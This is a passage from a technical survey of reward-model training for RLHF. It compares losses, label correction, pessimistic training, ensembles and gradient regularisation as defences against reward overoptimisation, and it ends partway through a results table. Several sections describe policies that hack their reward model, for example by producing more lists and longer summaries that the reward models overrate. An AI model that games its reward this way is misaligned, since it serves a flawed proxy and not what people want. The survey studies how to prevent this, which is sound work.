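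Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, name the features that should count instead. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and the researchers generate pairs that differ in one of these. They also generate pairs that differ mainly in other respects and label them as ties. If a tie counts as half a win for each answer, its loss is approximately

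0.69 + Δ²/8

for a small score gap Δ, so each tied pair acts as a squared penalty on its own gap. Unlike *Safe RLHF*'s penalty, this one shrinks a gap only where the two answers should be equally good. It doesn't require a list of irrelevant features, but it depends on the language model to identify the relevant ones, and an attribute missing from its list could end up treated as irrelevant.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) returns to separating features inside the reward model. It splits the representation of an answer into a causal and a non-causal part, and tests the resulting model, CausalRM, for sensitivity to length and flattery. On mathematical problems, the model's average reward varied little with the length of the preferred answers. The standard deviation across length groups was 0.03, though how small that is depends on the spread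 of the model's scores. The averages also combine different prompts, so they have the same limitation as ODIN's correlation. A more informative test would measure how often the model gives a higher score to the longer of two equally correct solutions to the same problem.

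## Margins, label smoothing and reweighted losses

Srivastava and colleagues' tied pairs regularise a reward model through its labels, without a separate penalty on the scores. Other methods apply the same idea to ordinary pairs by changing each pair's target or its weight in the loss. Lambert classes the best-known example, the margin in Meta's Llama 2, as regularisation, and says that most reward models use no regularisation beyond the standard loss. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) recommends label smoothing because it penalises overconfident predictions and so reduces overfitting. The term "regularisation" fits smoothing better than margins, since smoothing limits the gap between two scores and a margin widens it.

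### Label smoothing

A smoothed loss treats every label as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong:

loss = −(1 − ε)·log σ(Δ) − ε·log σ(−Δ)

Because −log σ(−Δ) equals −log σ(Δ) + Δ, this simplifies to

loss = −log σ(Δ) + ε·Δ

Label smoothing is therefore the Bradley-Terry loss plus a charge of ε for every unit of gap. The slope of the sum is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), which is zero when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, so the best gap is

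Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε)

The best gap is log 19, or about 2.9, at ε = 0.05, 4.6 at ε = 0.01 and 1.4 at ε = 0.2. On separable data, smoothing thus gives the scores a finite scale, much as a squared-score penalty does. A penalty with μ = 0.034 would have the same best gap as ε = 0.05. Smoothing does not fix the scores' zero point, because the loss still depends only on the gap.

Smoothing gives little protection against a wrong label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction. If the label contradicts a gap of 10, the slope of the plain loss is about 1 in magnitude and that of the smoothed loss is 0.95. Christiano's assumption of random labelling errors changes the predicted probability instead of the label, and brings the slope almost to zero. Smoothing does stop the network from driving the gap towards infinity on any pair, mislabelled or not.

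### Llama 2's margin

Annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) chose the better of two answers and also rated it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta's researchers wanted the scores to differ more where the answers did, so they required a larger gap for stronger ratings:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

"Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models" tested two sets of values for the margin m. From the strongest rating to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0.

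The margin shifts the loss curve to the right. At a gap of 1, the slope has magnitude 0.27 without a margin, 0.50 with m = 1 and 0.88 with m = 3. The slope never reaches zero, so on separable data the best gap is still infinite and the scores grow faster. Once the gap is well above m, the loss is roughly e^m · e^−Δ, so the margin multiplies the pair's weight by about 2.7 for m = 1 and 20 for m = 3. The margin therefore changes which pairs have the most influence, which can change the ranking.

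The ablation used the helpfulness reward model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs it ranked correctly for each rating.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The largest gains are on the pairs with the strongest ratings, as expected from a weight that favours them, but the average rises by only half a point. Meta's researchers held out 1,000 examples from each batch of annotations, and even if all 14 batches contributed to this test, chance alone would move each average by about 0.4 points. They argue, however, that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for the resulting chat model.

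The margin also pushed test scores towards two extremes, and larger margins did so more strongly. *Llama 2* warns that PPO can be sensitive to this change in the score distribution and suggests work on calibration. At a fixed KL coefficient, wider gaps between scores would weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward, so a more accurate reward model might not produce a better policy. The ablation did not test this, as it measured only accuracy and score distributions.

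Ratings of preference strength cost money, so researchers later looked for substitutes. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the reward model's confidence, and concludes that a good margin separates strong answers from weak ones without exaggerating subtle differences. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also aims for margins that vary from pair to pair.

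### Ten reward models as a test of the labels

Wang and colleagues combined margins and smoothing with a search for bad labels. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a different random order of the data for each. They measured the strength of each preference by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaging the result over the ten models. This average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on labels that marked the chosen answer as better.

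A negative strength usually indicated a doubtful label. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reward models trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest strength did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing those labels made the same pairs useful for training.

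Their adaptive margin uses the measured strength as m. The printed formula puts m outside the log-sigmoid, where it would not affect the gradient, so they presumably trained with Llama 2's form, which puts it inside. A negative margin then reduces a suspect label's effect on training. When the two scores are equal, the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.05 with m = −3, compared with 0.5 with no margin.

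The value of each technique depended on the pairs. On the strongest tenth, training loss fell quickly towards zero while validation loss rose. Smoothing helped there, the margin alone added little, and using both worked particularly well. On pairs with almost no difference between the answers, the margin helped slightly and smoothing hardly at all. The formula explains the second result, since at a gap of zero and ε = 0.05 smoothing only reduces the slope from 0.50 to 0.45. It also suggests why the combination suits strong preferences. If Δ − m replaces Δ in both terms of the smoothed loss, the best gap is

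Δ = m + log((1 − ε)/ε)

which is finite but larger for pairs with a stronger preference.

On the full dataset, correcting the labels mattered more than adding the margin. With the plain loss or the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. In tests that also used labels from GPT-4, results were steadier when the researchers reversed suspect labels, with or without the margin, or smoothed them and added the margin. These three versions scored lower on the original validation labels, but those labels contain the same kinds of error as the training data.

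The difference carried over to policy training, which Wang and colleagues ran using PPO without a KL penalty. The policy's KL divergence rose steadily with the three corrected reward models, but rapidly and erratically late in the run with the plain and margin-only ones. Smaller scores probably don't explain this, because reversing suspect labels made the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1 in about half as many steps as the plain loss did. GPT-4's judgements of the policies on 100 harmful and 100 ordinary prompts showed a clear improvement on the harmful prompts and a smaller one on the rest.

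This is good evidence for finding and correcting bad labels, though doing so requires training ten extra reward models. It is weaker evidence about smoothing every pair by the same amount, which the full comparison did not include. All ten models can also misclassify a genuine but rare preference as an error.

With longer training, scores for preferred and rejected answers rose together while the gap between them stayed about the same. None of these changes directly addresses this drift. A centring penalty can oppose it, unlike a loss that depends only on the gap.

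*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* used a margin and label smoothing as baselines for GRM. According to the paper, the margin emphasises differences in reward, and smoothing makes the model more tolerant of errors and so less prone to overfitting. Neither helped consistently across the tests.

### InternLM2's focal loss

The team behind InternLM2 had a different concern. Their reward model learned from 2.4 million preference pairs, and Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2 Technical Report*, wanted to prevent overfitting on the many easy ones. They adapted focal loss, which computer vision researchers use to concentrate training on hard examples. With P for σ(Δ), the predicted probability of the label, the ranking loss is

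loss = −(1 − 2·max(0, P − ½))^γ · log P

with γ = 2 by default. The factor in front of the logarithm is 1 for every pair the model ranks wrongly. It falls to 0.25 when the model gives the correct answer a 75% chance of winning, and to 0.04 at 90%. InternLM2 adds its score barrier as a separate term.

On separable data, the focal loss slows the growth of the gap Δ but does not stop it. At large gaps the loss falls as e^−3Δ instead of e^−Δ, so the gap grows about a third as fast on a logarithmic scale of training steps.

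The factor also depends on the scores. Unless the training code treats it as a constant, the slope of the loss jumps in magnitude from 0.50 when the preferred answer is just behind to 1.19 when it is just ahead. If labellers split evenly on a pair, the loss is then lowest at a gap of about 0.44 in either direction rather than at zero, so training pushes the reward model to favour one answer even though the labellers had no overall preference.

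The next table compares the losses on a single pair. The pull is how much the loss falls per unit of extra gap, and a negative pull narrows the gap. The last column assumes that three in four labellers agree and, for the margins, that labels on both sides have the same m.

| Loss | Pull at a gap of 1 | Pull at a gap of 3 | Best gap, all agree | Best gap, three in four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
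| Plain | 0.27 | 0.047 | None | 1.10 |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 0.22 | −0.003 | 2.9 | 0.97 |
| Margin, m = 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | None | 1.8 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | None | 3.7 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | 0.21 | 0.001 | None | 0.94 |

Label smoothing shrinks the scale of the rewards and margins enlarge it, so comparing policies trained with the same KL coefficient would favour one method or the other for reasons unrelated to the reward model's accuracy.

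The focal loss is risky when labels are noisy, because it gives mislabelled pairs the same large weight as hard ones. Suppose a model gives the better answer a 90% chance in each of 100 pairs, and ten of the labels are wrong. Under the plain loss, the correct labels contribute a total gradient of 90 × 0.1 = 9 with respect to the reward difference, and the wrong ones contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9 in the opposite direction, so they cancel. Under the focal loss, the correct labels contribute only about 1, while the wrong ones still contribute 9. Cai and colleagues trained for one epoch on a large dataset, which limits the damage, but the same loss could do harm on a small, noisy dataset.

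### Labels that change during training

*Iterative Data Smoothing*, by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, varies the amount of smoothing according to how well the data support each label. For example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and labellers compare the first two 1,000 times but the first and third only once. That single comparison has a 0.27 probability of favouring the third answer. If it does, the plain loss puts the third answer infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained without constraints always picks it. Zhu and colleagues regard comparisons with so few labels as the root of both overfitting in the reward model and overoptimisation in the policy.

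Their method starts with the ordinary labels, y = 1 for the preferred answer. After each epoch, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's own prediction:

new y = (1 − β)·y + β·σ(Δ)

In the language model experiments, β was 0.7. If the gap on a pair is 3 after the first epoch, its label becomes 0.97; if the gap is 0.2, the label becomes 0.68. If the model ranks the pair the wrong way by more than 0.92, the label drops below one half, so a single update reverses it. Wang and colleagues needed ten reward models to decide which labels to reverse, while this method uses one model partway through training.

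Frequently compared answers keep their labels because the model learns those labels before they move far. In the three-answer example, the first two answers should settle near 0.5 and −0.5, while the third stays close to its initial score of 0. The policy then picks the right answer even when the single comparison was wrong.

Zhu and colleagues describe this race between scores and labels with two equations for one pair. For n comparisons that all agree, a step size α for the scores and β for the labels, they reduce to

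rate of change of Δ = αn · (y − σ(Δ))

rate of change of y = β · (σ(Δ) − y)

The quantity Δ/(αn) + y/β therefore stays constant. Starting from Δ = 0 and y = 1, the pair comes to rest where

σ(−Δ) = (β/αn) · Δ

This is the condition for the best gap under a squared-score penalty with μ = 2β/(αn), though the paper doesn't mention the link. The penalty weakens as the number of comparisons grows. If α = β, the best gap is 0.40 after one comparison and 3.4 after 100 unanimous ones, whereas fixed label smoothing gives the same best gap in both cases. The squared-score penalty resembles Aouad and colleagues' ideal proxy in that it pulls poorly supported answers more strongly towards the average.

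When labels conflict, however, the equations' only resting point is a gap of zero, so training has to stop before the labels drift too far. The paper's theorem guarantees accurate gaps only while β times the training time is much smaller than 1. With β = 0.7 per epoch, the language model runs leave that range almost at once, so the theorem explains the idea but doesn't cover the experiments.

Those experiments used reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, with labels sampled from a larger reward model's preference probabilities. With the revised labels, the test loss kept falling long after training with the plain loss had begun to overfit. Returning to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch helped, because a bad set of revised labels could damage the model.

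This method handles random labelling errors best. If most labellers favour long answers, the model will learn to favour them too, and will then soften or reverse the labels that conflict with this preference. Zhu and colleagues trace overfitting and overoptimisation to variance in the preference data, but acknowledge that bias may also contribute.

### The Skywork-Reward comparison

The broadest test of alternative losses comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*. They trained Gemma-2-27B reward models for two epochs on 80,000 curated pairs and changed only the loss. Four of the alternatives have a direct bearing on the scale of the scores or on noisy labels:

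- Hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), stops pulling once the gap reaches m.
- Margin mean squared error, (Δ − m)², pulls the gap on every pair towards exactly m.
- Cross-entropy, −log σ(r_w) − log(1 − σ(r_l)), scores each answer separately as good or bad, which fixes the zero point.
- The tempered log replaces the logarithm with a power of σ(Δ). Its slope approaches zero when the model strongly disputes a label, so wrong labels have little influence.

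The others were two versions of focal loss and a Bradley-Terry loss that divides the reward gap by a temperature. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
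| Focal with penalty | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Hinge | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered log | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Margin mean squared error | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the plain loss is the best overall. In their introduction they also call it consistently better than the alternatives, which the table doesn't support. The version with a temperature beats the plain loss in three of the four categories, and focal loss beats it in two and ties in a third. The plain loss leads both overall only because of Chat, where 1.5 points amount to about five pairs. Removing roughly 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench raised the plain model's average from 93.8 to 94.3, a bigger change than switching from plain to focal loss. Replacing a public collection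 of 700,000 pairs with the curated 80,000 raised it by 5.7 points. It is safer to conclude that several losses perform about equally well on this data, that cross-entropy is clearly worse, and that the choice of data matters far more.

The "focal with penalty" loss uses InternLM2's ranking term, with the same factor and logarithm, but omits the score barrier. "Penalty" refers to the factor, which Liu and colleagues describe as discouraging predictions close to a tie. (Their printed formula subtracts the preferred answer's score from itself, which must be a misprint.) The 93.4 result is therefore evidence about the reweighting but not about the barrier.

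The comparison also leaves out label smoothing and Llama 2's rating-based margin, though its data was unlikely to show the benefit of either. In most pairs, an existing reward model had picked the best and worst of five answers, so the labels are consistent and the differences between the paired answers are large. A loss designed to resist wrong labels, such as the tempered log, has little to correct on such data and may still lose useful information from hard pairs.

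### Noisy labels in 2025 and 2026

Later results provide only indirect evidence on the Skywork verdict. Afsharrad and colleagues' 2026 reward model with learned thresholds made about a third fewer ranking errors on RewardBench than a plain one. This supports the premise of Llama 2's margin, that the strength of a preference is worth using, but not the margin itself, because the thresholds replace the pairwise loss. Srivastava and colleagues' tied pairs amount to label smoothing with ε = 0.5, where the loss is lowest when both responses get the same reward. They apply it only to pairs that should be equal, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' selective smoothing than to a uniform ε.

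Aouad and colleagues trained with the plain loss for a single epoch even when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and more data still raised the peak gold score. This shows that the plain loss can work despite substantial random noise when comparisons are plentiful, though they didn't test a robust loss for comparison. There is still little reason to replace the plain loss on clean data, but it is unclear whether a different loss would do better on noisy human labels. A useful test would be to train reward models with the plain, smoothed, margin and tempered losses on the same uncurated comparisons, then compare the resulting policies over a range of KL coefficients.

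## Pessimistic training, ensembles and policy penalties

Margins, smoothing and reweighted losses all act on pairs that labellers have compared, but overoptimisation mostly involves answers that labellers rarely or never compared. Many reward functions fit a finite dataset of labels about equally well but give different scores to such answers. Training produces one of these functions, and optimising the policy against it then favours the answers it overrates.

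Suppose labellers compare answer A with a reference answer B 100 times, and A wins 73 times. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A scores log(73/27), or about 1.0, above B. They compare answer C, which is really only as good as B, with B just four times. C has a 31% chance of winning at least three, which would put its estimated lead over B at log 3, or about 1.1, or more, and so ahead of A. With ten answers like C, there is a 98% chance that at least one overtakes A. Each of the ten estimates is as likely to be too low as too high, but a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer will nearly always pick one whose score is too high.

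### When maximum likelihood fails

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses a method called pessimism. The method keeps the maximum likelihood estimate, which minimises the plain loss, but scores each policy by the lowest value that any plausible reward function would give it.

In their model the reward is linear, r = θ·φ, where φ is a fixed vector of features such as the hidden state. The plausible reward functions are those with θ inside an ellipsoid around the estimate θ̂, and the lowest value over this ellipsoid has a closed form:

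θ̂·(φ − v) − f · √[(φ − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ − v)]

Here φ is averaged over the policy's answers, v is a reference vector, f is the radius of the ellipsoid and λ is a small constant. Σ summarises how the features of the two answers in each training pair differ. It is large in directions where the data contain many differences, so the penalty is small there and large in directions the comparisons hardly cover. The reference vector is needed because comparisons provide information only about differences between answers.

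If every answer has its own feature and B is the reference, an answer's penalty is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times labellers compared it with B. C's penalty is therefore five times A's. A constant of 2 makes the penalty about one standard error for closely matched answers. It lowers A's score from 1.0 to 0.8 and C's from 1.1 to 0.1, so the policy picks A. The penalty would not help if C had won all four comparisons, because C's estimated score would be infinite. Zhu and colleagues rule this out by assuming a known limit on the size of θ, and their guarantee requires a larger constant.

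Pessimism works because, with high probability, the ellipsoid contains the true θ, so no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, so its true value is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy. It therefore falls short of the best policy by at most twice that policy's penalty. This means the data only have to cover good answers well, whereas without pessimism they would have to cover every answer whose reward might be overestimated.

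Zhu and colleagues prove that the difference can be severe. They construct a problem with four answers in which the policy that maximises the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their simulations, with 10 to 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions for each sample size, agree with this. The reward estimate itself did improve with more data when they measured its error on the kinds of difference the comparisons contained. A reward model can thus keep getting better on held-out comparisons without producing a better policy. (They also show that InstructGPT's practice of splitting rankings into pairs gives a convergent estimate, though a loss on whole rankings uses the data more efficiently.)

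Pessimism changes the policy but leaves the estimate θ̂ the same. Zhu and colleagues call λ a regularisation parameter, but it isn't a term in the reward model's loss. They say the method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network, and suggest the KL penalty on the policy as a substitute. That substitute is rough because it doesn't depend on how many comparisons support an answer. The distance penalty in InfoRM's successor is more like the formula above, as it also divides by a covariance matrix, but its matrix describes the starting model's answers and not the compared pairs.

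### An adversarial reward function

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, put the pessimism into the reward function's own objective. For a given policy, the reward function r minimises

L(r) + η · average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)]

where L is the Bradley-Terry loss, y is an answer from the policy, y₀ is an answer from a baseline policy and η is a coefficient. The second part is the policy's advantage over the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels the free constant in the scores. The policy is then chosen to maximise this minimum, with a KL penalty.

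The term lowers the reward of the policy's answers, and only the comparisons resist it. Suppose the policy always gives answer C and the baseline always gives A. A share w of the training pairs compare the two, with the labels evenly split, and C appears in no other pair. The plain loss would give them equal rewards. With the extra term, C's reward falls below A's by

log[(w + 2η)/(w − 2η)]

At η = 0.01, the drop is 0.41 if w is 10% and 1.10 if w is 4%. If w is 2% or less, the reward falls to the bottom of its allowed range. This selective shrinkage is stronger than that of a squared-score penalty, and it acts on answers that appear in no comparison.

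#### From two players to one loss

Solving this directly would mean training a new reward function for every candidate policy. Liu and colleagues avoid that in two steps. They first swap the order of the two problems, so that the reward function is chosen against the best policy for it. They then write the reward in terms of that policy, much as in the derivation of the Generalizable Reward Model's text-generation loss. The terms in Z(x) cancel, and apart from a constant the objective becomes

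DPO loss + ηβ · average of [−log π(y₀ | x)]

The second term is a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline's answers. The method is called Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). When the baseline is the preferred answers in the dataset, RPO amounts to direct preference optimization plus imitation of those answers.

In the paper's example, there are three possible answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers a to b. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of a and b. A policy that never produces b and gives a and c a probability of one half each therefore minimises the loss, even though c is the worst answer. The extra term, which trains the policy to imitate a, moves all the probability to a.

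Unlike the language head in the Generalizable Reward Model, the policy in RPO determines the reward function up to a constant for each prompt, so the adversarial interpretation still holds. However, RPO has no separate reward model. The result supports adding a supervised loss to DPO but gives little guidance on what to add when training a reward model for PPO.

#### The theorem and the experiments

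The guarantee compares RPO's policy with any other policy π that the data cover. It assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of functions considered and that all rewards lie between 0 and R. The coverage coefficient C, which limits how much larger the reward errors can be on π's answers than on the training pairs, must be finite. For N comparisons, the shortfall in true reward is then at most

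[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4·KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√N)

with high probability, where ι grows with the complexity of the reward class. The swap also requires a condition similar to convexity, which linear reward functions satisfy but a neural network may not.

The bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√N, but its constant is so large that, with R = 5, C = 1, ι = 1 and a KL divergence of zero, it falls below 5, the largest possible shortfall, only after about 30 million comparisons. Liu and colleagues trained on datasets of about 60,000 prompts or fewer. The theorem therefore explains the form of the loss but can't be used to predict how well it will work at that scale.

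The experiments tested RPO with η = 0.005 on two models of about 7 billion parameters and otherwise used the same settings as DPO. GPT-4 compared the responses from RPO and DPO on 150 prompts from each dataset.

| Base model | Method | Head-to-head win rate | MT-Bench score | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 44.0% | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Mistral | RPO | 56.0% | 7.38 | 23.3% |
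| Gemma | DPO | 46.0% | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Gemma | RPO | 54.0% | 7.92 | 15.5% |

RPO is ahead in every comparison, but the margins are small. With 150 prompts, a win rate of 56% is about one and a half standard errors from an even split, and the AlpacaEval gain for Gemma is about one prompt out of 805.

The evidence that RPO reduces overoptimisation is weaker still. The probability of the preferred answers fell steadily during DPO training, which Liu and colleagues attribute to overoptimisation, and it was notably higher with RPO. But RPO's extra term directly rewards a high probability for those answers, so this was bound to happen. Liu and colleagues did not track a gold score during training, which would have been a more independent test.

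#### Optimism when new labels are available

Pessimism suits a fixed dataset. If labellers can judge the policy's new answers, optimism may be better, because the policy will try overrated answers and the new labels will correct their rewards. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) handles both cases with a single term, the highest KL-penalised value that any policy can reach under the current reward function. It adds this term to the reward's fitting loss when the data are fixed, and subtracts it when new labels keep arriving. After the same change of variables, subtracting the term pushes the policy away from the baseline's answers instead of training it to imitate them.

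In the example with four comparisons, optimism would raise C from 1.1 to 2.1 and A only from 1.0 to 1.2. The policy would then produce C, and a few dozen new labels would show that C is no better than B. Zhu and colleagues similarly advise collecting comparisons between the answers whose difference the existing comparisons cover worst.

### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between reward models trained on the same data. If they disagree about an answer, the data probably don't determine its score. Eisenstein and colleagues used the pair-sum penalty to give the members a common zero, and they also separated disagreement caused by the pretraining seed from disagreement caused by the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times with different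 seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five models with different pretraining seeds, while the members of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For the 3-billion-parameter models that scored summaries, accuracy averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When a model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models with a different pretraining seed gave them 2.35. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappears when a model with different pretraining scores the summaries, compared with about a tenth when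 the scoring model shares the pretraining.

Pretrain ensembles were accordingly more effective. The table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat a summary from the starting model when a larger T5 reward model scored both. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward model | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
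| Finetune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

One larger model is often as good a use of computation as five smaller ones. Five models of 770 million parameters have about the same win rate as one of 3 billion, despite having more parameters in total. Five models of 220 million do clearly worse than one of 770 million.

Most of the gain from using an ensemble seems to come from averaging out the members' independent errors, rather than from caution about uncertain answers. If caution were the main source, taking the minimum of the members' scores or subtracting the standard deviation from their mean should beat the plain mean. In most tests the plain mean was at or near the top, and the cautious rules were slightly ahead only with smaller models on summaries.

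#### Ensembles combined with a KL penalty

In PPO training, the benefit depended on the KL coefficient. The next table shows the larger reward model's score for assistants trained against 220-million-parameter reward models, with the mean score for both ensembles.

| KL coefficient | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
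| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

With a strong KL penalty, the three perform almost equally well, because the policy stays close to answers on which the reward models agree. With a weak penalty, the policy trained against the single model does badly, and the pretrain ensemble prevents much of the damage. Comparing each column's best result is fairer than comparing a single row, since averaging can also shrink the scale of the scores. The pretrain ensemble still does better by that measure, with 1.75 against 1.43. But a single 3-billion-parameter model reached 2.32, so model size again mattered more than ensembling.

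These scores may be too favourable, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these data, as a judge. Its ratings confirmed that ensembles beat single models, but also showed more reward hacking under PPO.

#### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members make. When an assistant was trained against a pretrain ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data, the share was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers, so a check for a correlation between lists and labels would have found none. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. Policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with few numbers,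 which reduced the opportunities for error.

If all five reward models in an ensemble add 1.9 to 2.1 points for a list, they barely disagree, and every aggregation rule keeps nearly the whole bonus. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They also object that the worst-case methods of Zhu and colleagues and others account for the limited number of comparisons but not for faults in the features learned during pretraining. Pessimism would not correct a systematic bias among labellers either, since more labels would only make the biased estimate more certain.

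#### Merging reward models

Scoring with five networks takes about five times as much compute as scoring with one. Merging reduces this by averaging the networks' weights into a single network. With linear heads on the same fixed hidden states, the averaged head gives exactly the average of the five scores. With whole networks, the merged score only approximates that average, and the approximation depends on the networks staying close to one another.

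Merging suits reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Networks with different pretraining seeds usually store their features in different places, so averaging their weights directly would destroy most of what they had learned. Merging therefore can't use the diversity in pretraining seeds that helped most in the five-by-five experiment. A merged model also returns only one score, so developers can't see where the original models disagreed. UMM-RM, from December 2025, is a merging method and so needs less compute than an ensemble. Averaged weights can still be a strong baseline, as in the InfoRM experiments.

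### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Another approach leaves the reward model as it is and changes how the policy learns from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in February 2026, replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the policy's gradient:

maximise J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

J is the policy's average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ is a coefficient. The penalty favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the score. To estimate its effect, the researchers compute the gradient, take a tiny step along it, compute the gradient again and divide the difference between the two gradients by the step size. In one run this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

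#### Why flat regions might be more accurate

The argument assumes that the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. If the reward model gives two similar answers very different scores, it must then be wrong about them. The paper calls such pairs sharp. Let M be the most that the true reward can differ between two similar answers, K a larger gap in the reward model's scores, and P the probability that two answers from the policy are similar and have a score gap above K. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's answers then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

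2 · [σ(K) − σ(M)]² · P

With M = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. This lower bound is smaller at a flat maximum because sharp pairs are rarer there.

A smaller lower bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, because the reward model can be wrong in other ways. The proof also uses a Gaussian policy over continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. The researchers acknowledge these problems and the risk that the method could lead a policy into a region that is flat but wrong.

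The measurements give the idea some support. In a run on Reddit summaries, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the policy and the reward model's loss on the policy's answers fell together. With strong gradient regularisation, this loss dropped below its initial value, which did not happen with a KL penalty. Ranking accuracy would have been a clearer measure, since two answers in a flat region may have nearly equal scores, which keeps the loss close to 0.69 whether or not the reward model ranks them correctly.

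#### Resetting the reference model

The researchers first tested a less direct way of reaching flat regions. They kept the KL penalty but reset its reference model to the current policy, by default every 200 steps. The win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy against reference summaries, measured with the gold reward model, rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. The win rate also rose for two of the other three policies and fell from 82.5% to 82.0% for the third.

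This result is surprising given the closed-form solution. Each reset multiplies the policy's probabilities by another factor of exp(r/β), so the optimal policy after k rounds is the same as after one round with a coefficient of β/k. In practice, a single run with a weaker penalty reached a similar proxy score but a much lower gold score. Gradually weakening the penalty helped, but less than the resets did. The path training takes evidently matters as well as its theoretical endpoint. A reward model penalty that only shrinks the scores could therefore affect a real run in ways that its equivalence to a larger KL coefficient would not predict.

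#### Results against the KL penalty

In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 Nano labelled the reward models' training data and judged the final policies against reference answers on the AlpacaFarm prompts. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and stopped training early. The table shows win rates.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
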